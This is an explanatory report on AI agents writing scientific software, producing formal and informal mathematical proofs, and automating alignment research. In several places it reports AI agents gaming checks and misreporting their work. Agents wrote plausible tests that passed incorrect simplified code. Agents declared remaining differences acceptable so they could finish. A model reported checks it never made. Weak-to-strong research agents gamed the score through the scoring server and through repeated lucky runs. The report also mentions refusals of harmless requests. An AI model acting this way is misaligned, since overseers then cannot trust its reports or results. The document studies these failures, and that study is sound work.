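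The reference program can itself be wrong or approximate, and none of these practices addresses that. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026) compares a different method with CLASS-PT. The two agreed better once the cosmologists had separated the ripple from the smooth part the way CLASS-PT does, copied its approximations for the blurring, and corrected for three further subtleties in it. An agent rewarded for matching CLASS-PT will reproduce such approximations as faithfully as the physics. For CLAX, Mishra-Sharma sensibly asked for agreement with the reference program, CLASS, to within 0.1%, because CLASS and its main rival, CAMB, typically differ by about that much.

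### How much one case can support

Nguyen argues that whether he could trust the output depended mainly on the design of the supervision, not the capability of the model. The study can't establish this because he didn't run the project with weaker supervision or a different model for comparison. He intervened only when the agent was stuck, so he had little chance to see an intervention make things worse. The cost of the 57 sessions is also unknown, because the transcripts were gone by the time he came to calculate it.

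The study does show well how each failure happened. The code, the changelog and the classification of issues are public, so a reader who disagrees with a row can check it. The study is also good evidence that a wrong program can pass its test suite, since one example is enough to show that.

Other developers have found that the choice of model matters a great deal. In early 2025, Sergey Feldman tried to move an immunology program called MHCflurry to a new software framework, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. He got one component working in a week, then gave up. The port succeeded a year later, and Feldman now thinks it was practically impossible before Claude Opus 4.5 or an equivalent GPT model, however good the tools around it. Good supervision may determine whether a capable model's output can be trusted, but it wasn't enough to complete the port with the earlier models.

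### Eight projects in OpenAI's field report

Feldman's account comes from *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a July 2026 field report in which Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues collected eight projects, nearly all from the life sciences.

OpenAI sells the kind of agent that the report recommends. The two researchers who led the report work there, and OpenAI staff took part in three of the eight projects. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes the report as part of the company's wider push into science, which includes a model for the life sciences. Li and colleagues asked for accounts of completed projects, so failed projects were unlikely to appear. They did not reproduce every benchmark, and they leave responsibility for the figures to the contributors. But several contributors used Anthropic's Claude Code, and many describe their agents' mistakes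 at length, which OpenAI had no commercial reason to want.

The work ranged from maintenance to complete redesign:

| Project | What the agents did | Main check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyvcf2 | Modernized how a library for genetic data is built and released | Existing tests | Now part of the library |
| HI.SIM | Made small speed improvements to a simulator of DNA sequencing | Identical output, byte for byte | 31% less running time |
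| hifiasm | Sped up a program that assembles genomes | Same ordering of DNA reads | 14.7% less running time on human data |
| MHCflurry | Moved an immunology model to a new framework | Same predictions within small tolerances | Released as version 2.2.0 |
| bayesm | Rewrote a statistics package, then added new methods | Agreement of average estimates | At least 2.3 times faster |
| rustar-aligner | Rewrote STAR, which matches RNA fragments to a genome | Same result for each fragment | Over 99.8% agreement |
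| RustQC | Merged 15 quality-control tools into one | Same numerical output | Over 60 times faster |
| HelixForge | Rebuilt a tool that plants known mutations in genetic data | Accuracy of the planted mutations | About 60 times faster |

#### RustQC

Philip Ewels of the company Seqera combined 15 tools that check the quality of RNA-sequencing data into a single program, RustQC. On a dataset of 186 million reads (short stretches of sequence), the old tools took a total of 15 hours and 34 minutes, and RustQC took 14 minutes and 54 seconds. Its numerical output was equivalent to theirs. Most of the old tools each read the data separately, while RustQC reads it once. The old tools together moved nearly 2.5 terabytes to and from disk, compared with 0.1 terabytes for RustQC.

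The sixtyfold figure is based on the combined running time of the old tools, although a laboratory could run several of them at once. If all 15 ran side by side, a user would still wait about 9 hours and 45 minutes for the slowest one, and RustQC would be about 39 times faster. The first version took days to write, and making its output agree with the old tools' output took another month of close supervision.

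#### bayesm

The R package bayesm, which marketing researchers use to estimate consumers' preferences, was harder to test because its methods draw random samples, so two correct programs give slightly different answers. Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had GPT-5.2 rewrite the package in Rust, mostly by telling the model to continue. They accepted a result if each average estimate was within a quarter of a standard deviation of the original package's estimate.

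On data from a digital camera survey with 332 respondents, the new program was 2.31 times faster on one processor thread and 4.35 times faster on eight. With twice as many random draws, it was 2.71 and 9.51 times faster. The largest difference from the old estimates was 0.237 standard deviations, just inside the limit of 0.25. Bai and Ho spent less than five hours guiding the model. They suspect that newer models would need less guidance, but they didn't test this.

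### Who wrote the acceptance tests

According to Li and colleagues, people defined success and judged whether the agent had achieved it in seven of the eight projects. In the eighth, HI.SIM, GPT-5.2 received a single prompt asking it to find and test improvements, and it built its own benchmarks and checks. The new program had to produce exactly the same bytes as the old one. This limited the risk, because the agent could not dismiss any difference as unimportant.

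In the other projects, the division of labour was less clear than one might infer from "seven of eight", because agents often helped build the tests. For the basic rewrite of bayesm, the researchers told GPT-5.2 to check its work against synthetic data and barely intervened until it had reproduced all the functions. Their main contribution to the testing was the idea of repeating published studies with the new program.

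Incorrect code could pass the tests that agents wrote. James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute, who built a library for compressing sequencing data with Claude Code, found that the agent kept substituting simplified, incorrect methods and writing plausible tests that those methods passed. He caught this by reading the code after every round. Tests could also fail when the program was correct. At MinosAI, the company behind HelixForge, a faulty audit reported a bias in the data, and the agents changed the program in response.

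The choice of test data mattered as much as the choice of criterion. When OpenAI's Suyash Shringarpure first asked the model for a faster hifiasm, its proposals included doing fewer rounds of error correction and fixing the size of data structures to suit his small practice dataset. Such changes are close to metric gaming, raising a score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. Nguyen describes the constant 0.27 similarly. Shringarpure then gave the model more detailed instructions and judged its proposals on data it had not used for practice. The best proposal cut the running time by 25.1% on held-out synthetic data, but by only 14.7% on real human data.

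### Confident errors that experts caught

Ewels calls agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong". While working on RustQC, the agent rarely missed the remaining differences from the old tools, but it would declare them acceptable so it could finish. He didn't read the code line by line, but he never let the model decide whether its own output was correct.

rustar-aligner shows how an error can hide in a part of the output that a test leaves out. On 10,000 reads from yeast, the program agreed with STAR on 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired reads, after allowing for ties that STAR itself settles at random. The comparison covered five properties of each read, such as its position in the genome. When the team ran the program inside a complete analysis pipeline, they found that it had been adding 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average. Quality scores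 were not among the five properties. The yeast test is also fairly easy, since few yeast genes have the gaps that make human RNA hard to match.

The same team also stalled for a long time, at around 90% agreement. Every fix made some test worse, so the agent undid it and started again. Nguyen's 33 sessions followed the same pattern, but here the design was sound, and fixing one bug exposed another. The team let the agent add tracking messages to STAR as well and follow single reads through both programs until they diverged. They also allowed test results to get worse for a while. A stalled score is a reason for the supervisor to investigate, but the score alone doesn't show whether to replace the design or keep going.

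The hardest errors to find were in two methods that Bai and Ho added to bayesm after the rewrite. One explores plausible values of the model's parameters in steps, using each parameter's variance to take longer steps where the range is wide. The agent's code supplied one divided by the variance instead, so the parameters that varied most got the shortest steps. In the first test model, all the parameters varied by about the same amount, so the mistake affected them equally. Another part of the program compensated, and the results agreed with the old method. In a second model, one parameter varied about nine times as widely as the others, and the method failed.

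Simulation-based calibration revealed another bug in the same code that the comparison of averages had missed. The researcher picks a true value at random from the distribution the model assumes, simulates data from it, runs the program on those data, and notes where the true value ranks among the program's guesses. Over hundreds of repetitions, a correct program produces every rank about equally often, but here the ranks for one parameter were lopsided. Simulation-based calibration needs no reference program, so it can test features that the old software never had.

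The other new method, a copy of an existing extension called HART, gave predictions that correlated at 0.991 with the original's, but 11 of its 14 coefficients were off by more than the allowed quarter of a standard deviation. HART pulls each coefficient towards zero by an amount that depends on that coefficient's own scale. The agent had replaced this rule with one fixed number, and no single number could be right for every coefficient. This was the same kind of mistake as 0.27, made in another field and with a model from another company.

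Some contributors had a second agent look for errors. The MHCflurry team alternated between Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found that each caught mistakes the other missed. But the reviews could also lead the agents to add unnecessary code, which introduced new bugs, and a person still had to do a lot of questioning. Agents were no use for judging pictures. Ferguson's agent would say that a plot looked right when its labels overlapped or an axis was wrong, so he checks more than 900 plots by eye before each release of his plotting library.

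### When the supervisor cannot see the result

Ferguson can at least recognize a bad plot, but the supervisor described in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) could judge only part of what her agents built. She had no formal training in software engineering and would not have learned much from reading the code. She used Claude Code to create a platform for a healthcare practice, with scheduling, payroll and support for note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice in the summer of 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

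She approved each plan before the agent started. A separate agent reviewed the code without access to the earlier conversation, and she tried the result on a private copy of the platform before releasing it. The agents had no access to real patient data. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies without showing any of them the others' answers. She told the interviewers that she didn't trust a test just because it passed, so she also recreated a fault on purpose and confirmed that the right test failed.

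This worked well for anything she could open and use. The clearest failures were in things she could learn about only through other software:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running, and nothing reported that it had stopped.
- One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 5 of 20 checks never run and the other 15 pass, such a report shows 100%.
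- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly triggered an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform.

The last failure was the most serious because the monitor could act on its mistake without approval. The others only gave false reassurance, although a missing backup could have become much more serious if somebody had needed it.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with three public lists of common security weaknesses and the relevant American health-privacy rules. The checks addressed 69 of 84 items. That is a respectable figure for someone without training, but it only counts which checks existed, and the backup monitors show that a check can exist without working. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that her method led to fewer faults. The operator helped to create both the platform and the supervision method, so her account may be too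 favourable, though the records confirm that things went wrong.

Her two kinds of outcome differ mainly in whether anyone has inspected the result directly, and less in how technical they are. She could have judged a backup without reading any code by having it restored to an empty machine and comparing the files with the originals. This reference test would have shown her what the monitors did not.

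## Mathematics, where a program can check the proof

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas a reference test covers only the inputs somebody chose, which is how the constant 0.27 got through. A program can check a proof line by line if someone has written it in a language the program can process, but a person still has to read the statement being proved to check that it says what was intended.

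### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. An ordinary proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in. In a Lean proof, every step must follow from axioms, definitions or previously checked theorems, and a small core program verifies each step in the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote it. An author can postpone a step by writing "sorry" in its place, and Lean then marks the theorem as unfinished. When OpenAI published ten formal proofs in August 2026, Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* and Quartz (2026) both reported that they contained no "sorry".

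A count of zero means that the proofs are complete. It doesn't mean that they prove what their authors had in mind. Twin primes, for example, are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and a famous conjecture holds that there are infinitely many such pairs. Suppose an agent returns this theorem with a complete proof:

```
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, n < p ∧ p ≤ q ∧ q ≤ p + 2 ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime
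```

In words, for every whole number n there are primes p and q, both larger than n, where q is at least p and at most p + 2. Lean accepts the proof, and the theorem is true. But "p ≤ q" allows p and q to be the same number, so the agent can take any prime above n and use it twice. Euclid proved that there is always such a prime. If the line had "p < q" instead, it would state the twin prime conjecture. Lean does not check whether the name "twin_primes" matches the statement.

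A person who knows the conjecture can find this mistake without reading any of the proof. The same person also has to judge whether the result is worth having, because Lean would accept a proof of a known theorem, such as Euclid's, as readily as a proof of a new one. In October 2025, in an episode that did not involve Lean, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

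### A problem from Donald Knuth

*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) records a small collaboration almost step by step. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, needed the answer to a puzzle for the next volume of his textbook. The puzzle involves a block of m × m × m points, with three one-way streets leaving each point, one along each dimension. A street that runs off one side comes back in on the opposite side. The task is to divide the streets into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. For m = 3 there are 27 points and 81 streets. Knuth wanted a rule that works for every m above 2.

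| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Posed the problem and solved m = 3 | Knuth |
| Found solutions by computer for m = 4 to 16 | Filip Stappers, a friend of Knuth |
| Found a rule for odd m | Claude Opus 4.6, run by Stappers |
| Tested the rule for every odd m from 3 to 101 | Stappers |
| Proved that the rule always works | Knuth |
| Translated Knuth's proof into Lean | Kim Morrison |
| Found a rule for even m from 8 upwards | GPT-5.3-Codex, run by Ho Boon Suan |
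| Proved the rule for even m | GPT-5.4 Pro, run by Ho |

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words and told it to update a progress file after every program it ran. Claude went through 31 explorations in about an hour. Simple formulas failed, and m = 3 alone had about 10²¹ possibilities, too many to try them all. In exploration 15, Claude sorted the points into layers by the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m, where i, j and k are a point's coordinates. Every street leads from one layer to the next, which made the problem much easier to organize. Random search then found solutions for individual values of m but no pattern, and after exploration 25 Claude noted that it needed "pure math."

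Exploration 27 nearly worked. It produced three round trips that were each valid alone but used the same streets at a few points. By exploration 29, Claude had shown that this approach could not be fixed. It went back to a solution from exploration 20 and noticed that the choice of street in each layer depended on only one coordinate. It used this to write a short program that gave correct answers for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

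The agent in Nguyen's cosmology project spent 33 sessions working within one design, whereas Claude dropped a dozen ideas in an hour. The mathematics problem probably made ideas easier to drop, because a program can follow a proposed round trip and count the points, so a wrong idea fails immediately and completely. Nguyen's agent had an error figure that it could always try to reduce a little more.

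The hour went less smoothly than it appears from the log. Stappers had to restart Claude when it stopped on random errors, and lost some search results each time. He also had to remind it to update its notes after every two or three programs. When he asked for a rule for even m, Claude got stuck and eventually couldn't write and run its own programs correctly, so he gave up. In a later attempt of about four hours, Claude spent the last part mostly speeding up its search instead of looking for a rule. Stappers suggested a standard solver from Google, which found individual solutions within seconds but did not lead to a rule.

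#### From fifty tests to a proof

Stappers had tested the rule for 50 values of m. Knuth's proof also covers the infinitely many others and shows why m has to be odd. In one part of the first round trip, the third coordinate goes up by 2 each time the path returns to layer 0. If m is 5, the coordinate takes all five values, in the order 3, 0, 2, 4, 1. If m were 4, it would alternate between two values and miss the other two.

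Morrison's Lean version was online by 4 March, within a week of the note's first date. Knuth was glad of it because, he writes, "I've been getting more errorprone lately." In the appendix of the 6 March revision, one rule for the second round trip mistakenly applies when 0 < s < m + 1, where s is the layer number. The upper bound in Claude's program is m − 1. The slip is harmless, and a human reader will probably correct it without noticing. In Lean, someone would have to reconcile the two rules that now overlap before the proof could pass the check.

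For even m, Ho asked GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that the rule from GPT-5.3-Codex always works, and got a 14-page paper that needed no editing. Knuth calls it "apparently flawless". Knuth mentions no Lean version, so confidence in the even case depends on how carefully people have read the proof.

### Google's AI co-mathematician

Most research does not start from a problem that can be stated in two sentences. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace that Google DeepMind built for this more open-ended research, using its Gemini models. All its proofs are informal, so reviewer agents and people, rather than Lean, check them.

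The user talks to one agent, the project coordinator, which first tries to clarify the question. In the published walkthrough, a mathematician wants upper bounds on the size of a shape that can get around both a left-hand and a right-hand corner, a variant of the moving sofa problem. The coordinator asks which variants the user means, and whether any new bound will do or only a proof that the best known shape is optimal. It then drafts a research question and a list of goals. The user changes the wording, and no work begins until the user approves.

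Each goal then gets one or more workstreams. Each workstream has a coordinator, which can create more agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. One sofa workstream collects earlier methods, another builds and justifies the software for a computer search, and a third runs the search once the software is ready. The workstreams share files, and the system records failed attempts.

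A coding agent can declare its work finished only after the code passes its tests and a reviewer agent approves it. The reviewer also checks the expected answers in those tests. If any reviewer is not satisfied with a workstream's report, the report reaches the user with a warning that it may contain unresolved problems. Notes in the report's margin give the source of each claim.

The mathematician can steer the agents at any time without stopping them. In the walkthrough, the search is too slow, so the coordinator asks for help, and the user suggests a way to discard hopeless cases early and requests new workstreams on other approaches. *MathCoPilot* (2026) describes a similar system with finer control, in which the mathematician chooses a strategy, edits an outline of the proof, and can hand any single claim in it to a prover agent.

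#### Three mathematicians' results

Marc Lackenby used the co-mathematician on a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions about groups. A presentation defines a group by generators and relations. For example, a generator a with the relation a³ = 1 gives a group with three elements, and without the relation the group is infinite. A presentation of a finite group is "just finite" if removing any one relation makes the group infinite. The example is just finite, but it would not be with the superfluous relation a⁶ = 1 added, because removing either relation would leave a finite group. The question was whether every finite group has at least one just finite presentation.

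The system started one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. A coding agent found two presentations that failed to be just finite, but the coordinator recognized that this did not settle the question, since the same group can have other presentations. During review, a reviewer agent found a method that might prove the opposite, and the workstream pursued that instead. A reviewer found a gap in the resulting proof. Lackenby read the rejected draft, thought the strategy was very clever, and realized he could fill the gap, which showed that the answer is yes. He then generalized the result, added examples and sent the paper back for a last review, which found two minor issues.

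Gergely Bérczi uploaded a note with background, known methods and hints from earlier attempts with another Google system. He conjectured that certain coefficients are positive and form a log-concave sequence, meaning that the square of each term is at least the product of its neighbours. Before trying to prove one of these conjectures, an agent calculated small cases and found that it was false for n = 1 and 2. The agent proved a corrected version instead. People were still checking this proof and a second one in detail when Zheng and colleagues published.

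This misstatement is the opposite of the one in the twin prime example. Bérczi's original statement was false, so nobody could have proved it in Lean, and the attempt would have exposed the mistake. Lean can accept a proof of a statement that is true but too weak, so checking the proof would not reveal that mistake.

Semon Rezchikov brought the system a technical question from his research on Hamiltonian systems, the mathematics of classical mechanics. He got a lemma that essentially answered the question, and its proof withstood careful checking. He also valued being shown that another idea was a dead end, because he could easily have spent a week on it.

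All three worked without help from DeepMind's researchers. However, the team chose which cases to report and acknowledges that other users found the tool less effective. Lackenby thinks the tool works best when the user knows the area. His case supports this, because someone without his knowledge would have seen only a failed proof.

#### What the reviewer agents missed

An agent that can't repair an argument but must satisfy the reviewers may keep rewriting it until they can no longer see the flaw. Zheng and colleagues call this relatively rare but give no rate. It is also the worst kind of error for the user, because the final version is hard for people to untangle too. In other cases, the agents never agree, and the argument gets more fanciful with each revision. Early users learned to recognize a workstream in this state and trust it less. Finally, mathematicians associate clean typesetting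 with careful thought, so they can be misled by flawed proofs that language models have typeset well.

OpenAI had a milder version of the same difficulty with First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by leading experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether answers to such problems are correct without expert review. After hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of its ten attempts likely to be correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt OpenAI had been confident in turned out to be wrong.

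### The 722 manuscripts

In August, OpenAI released ten results, few enough for its staff to vouch for. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the staff write that they helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs and take responsibility for their correctness. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes these as raw research data, not polished papers.

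People did little to steer the work. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the number of problems posed at roughly 4,000. It also mentions a few exceptions to the standard procedure, including a paper on the Riemann zeta function that a person edited for readability.

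If each family answers one of those problems, the model produced something publishable for about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants the company to publish the failed problems too, which would show where the model is weak.

About 42% of the main results, or roughly 156, came with Lean proofs. For the others, the repository includes a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to the computer science and combinatorics papers, repeats this warning at the top of its list.

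#### What happened to them afterwards

The warning proved right within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

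Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, but it might not have helped with a wrong hypothesis or a missing citation. Even this first batch of corrections therefore includes the kinds of problems that people still have to find themselves when a proof is formally checked.

Confirmation takes longer, and on 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Press coverage from then until late November was about errors and doubts and did not include any particular manuscript that outsiders had confirmed in full, though specialists may well have confirmed some without making the news. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without a Lean version. The independent advisory group that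 OpenAI consulted did not check the mathematics and, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, stressed that its involvement did not validate the results.

### Proofs that nobody has read

The most prominent formal proof in the release is of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own before the rumoured AI proof appeared. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he is "pretty sure" the proof is right because it has a Lean certificate, though hardly any human had understood it or the other proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he has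 known her, tried to read the proof that night and found that much of it made no sense to her.

With a proof checker, an expert can be nearly certain that a theorem is true and have almost no idea why. Before proof checkers, a mathematician who believed a new theorem had usually followed the argument or trusted somebody who had. Here Aaronson trusts Lean and whoever wrote the formal statement, rather than the model or a reader of the proof.

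On 26 October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Proving this is the first half of a famous prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean version of the proof corresponded to the problem. The members wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof.

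I think this is a reasonable basis for believing the theorem. Schwartz's Claude reported checks it had never made, and Google's reviewer agents sometimes approved an argument because its flaw had become hard to see. A formal proof is much less exposed to either failure, since anyone can run Lean again and get the same result. But the committee had to get the comparison right. The formal version is about a million lines long, and the statement depends on definitions that may take an expert to judge. If the model also wrote the formal statement, it could have made the statement easier to prove, just as an agent that writes its own tests can make them easier to pass. Even a slip as small as writing "≤" for "<" would be enough to change what was proved.

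The argument in a paper can also differ from the formal proof. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A study by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, mathematicians who spend months on the paper are studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

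#### Why reading is now the bottleneck

Zheng and colleagues point out that a system can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to verify it. If each of the 722 manuscripts took three days, one mathematician would need about ten working years to verify them all. Complete Lean proofs for all of them would shorten this a lot, since checking a statement takes less time than checking a proof. Mathematicians would still need just as long to understand the ideas, which they have to do if they want to use a method elsewhere.

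Bad writing makes the problem worse. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI slop. But it also quotes Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, who noticed that the papers he looked at cite other people's work better. The writing may improve. Ho asked GPT-5.4 Pro to explain why the rule for even m works, and Knuth was happy with the explanation. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on the major results.

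Somebody also has to decide what is worth reading. With Knuth's puzzle, someone already wanted the answer, but some of the questions in OpenAI's release are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself.

When few experts can read a proof, it also matters who sees it first. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow certain computations must be. It published the formal proof and left the verification and explanation to a group whose leaders include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the company's mathematical advisers recommend against giving selected people early access to results. They warn that the company benefits from those experts' reputations and that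 other researchers start late. They would prefer that results go into public archives, with Lean proofs and information on how the company chose the problems, and that the experts who work through the results receive funding.

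## Alignment research by agents given a score to improve

Lean accepts or rejects a whole proof. In many other fields, the best automatic check is a score, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly. An agent can work on raising a score for days without help, but someone then has to find out whether what the score is meant to measure has improved too. Anthropic ran two experiments of this kind in 2026, both in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend.

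### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to train AI models more capable than themselves and correct work they can't fully judge. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of that problem, with a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. If the strong model copies the labels exactly, it repeats the weak model's mistakes. It may do better, though, because even poor labels can be enough to bring out what it learned in earlier training.

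Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 85%. A student that scores 70% has recovered 10 points of the 25-point gap, so its PGR is 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student scores the same as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative PGR. Calculating PGR requires correct labels, which nobody would have for a problem that people can't judge.

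### Nine agents on one problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The models being trained had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The student was about eight times the size of the teacher, and both were small enough that one training run took less than two hours.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000. In the example above, raising the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 would mean going from about 66% correct to 84%.

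The researchers deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure of success, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls this problem "unusually well-suited to automation". They chose the two models, assembled the data, removed patterns that might reveal answers, and kept the correct labels on a separate scoring server. They also gave the agents working code for the older methods and a forum for sharing findings. Each agent started from a different, intentionally vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents did the rest, from proposing ideas to analysing the results.

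The vague suggestions helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human PGR. More detailed guidance was harmful. In preliminary trials, agents given a fixed workflow rushed into full experiments, while agents without one first tested an idea in a small experiment.

The comparison with the human baseline overstates the agents' advantage. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours tuning existing methods. The agents had about seven times as long and were free to invent new methods. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data guided their search, and the best score from many attempts on the same test partly reflects luck.

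One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, needs no labels known to be correct. It treats each of the teacher's labels as evidence that could be wrong. Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right 65% of the time on examples like this. The weight for A is 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28 and the weight for B is 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.13, so A still has a 68% chance of being better. The student trains on that probability instead of the teacher's answer. The method then uses the student's predictions to re-estimate how often the teacher is wrong, corrects the labels again, and repeats.

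#### Results elsewhere

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to the new tasks of judging whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They adjusted settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

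A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training systems, produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method it tried as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the label-correcting method above, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the record of 0.97. That method needs useful first guesses from the strong model, and Sonnet 4's guesses were too weak to correct many labels. The team tried only one simple way of getting them and suspects a better one exists. A single trial can't show that the agents' methods fail on large models, but there is no evidence yet that they work on them.

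The agents also gamed the metric. They found regularities in the data that predicted the answers without any help from the teacher, repeated runs until one scored well by chance, and used the scoring server to learn about the hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found other ways to do it. Some of the shortcuts also worked on test questions from a different source or difficulty level, where researchers normally expect shortcuts to fail. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues recommend testing every method on a new dataset, and Anthropic adds that people need to inspect the methods as well as the results.

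### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) gave agents several scores to raise at once. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistakes), claims that a source doesn't support, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt got about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents could not use benchmark questions as training data or have the small model imitate a stronger one.

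People selected three to five public benchmarks for each failure after reading about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark. The score for a benchmark is the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that training closes, so a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore gets 0, though its ordinary average is 60%.

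Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in Petri, a tool in which models improvise conversations to provoke bad behaviour and grade the replies. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

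Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. One team of agents tried to improve the score on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads). Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on another. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and on average their gains didn't carry over either. Some of their methods raised the score by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

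#### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. Chen's team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to do so.

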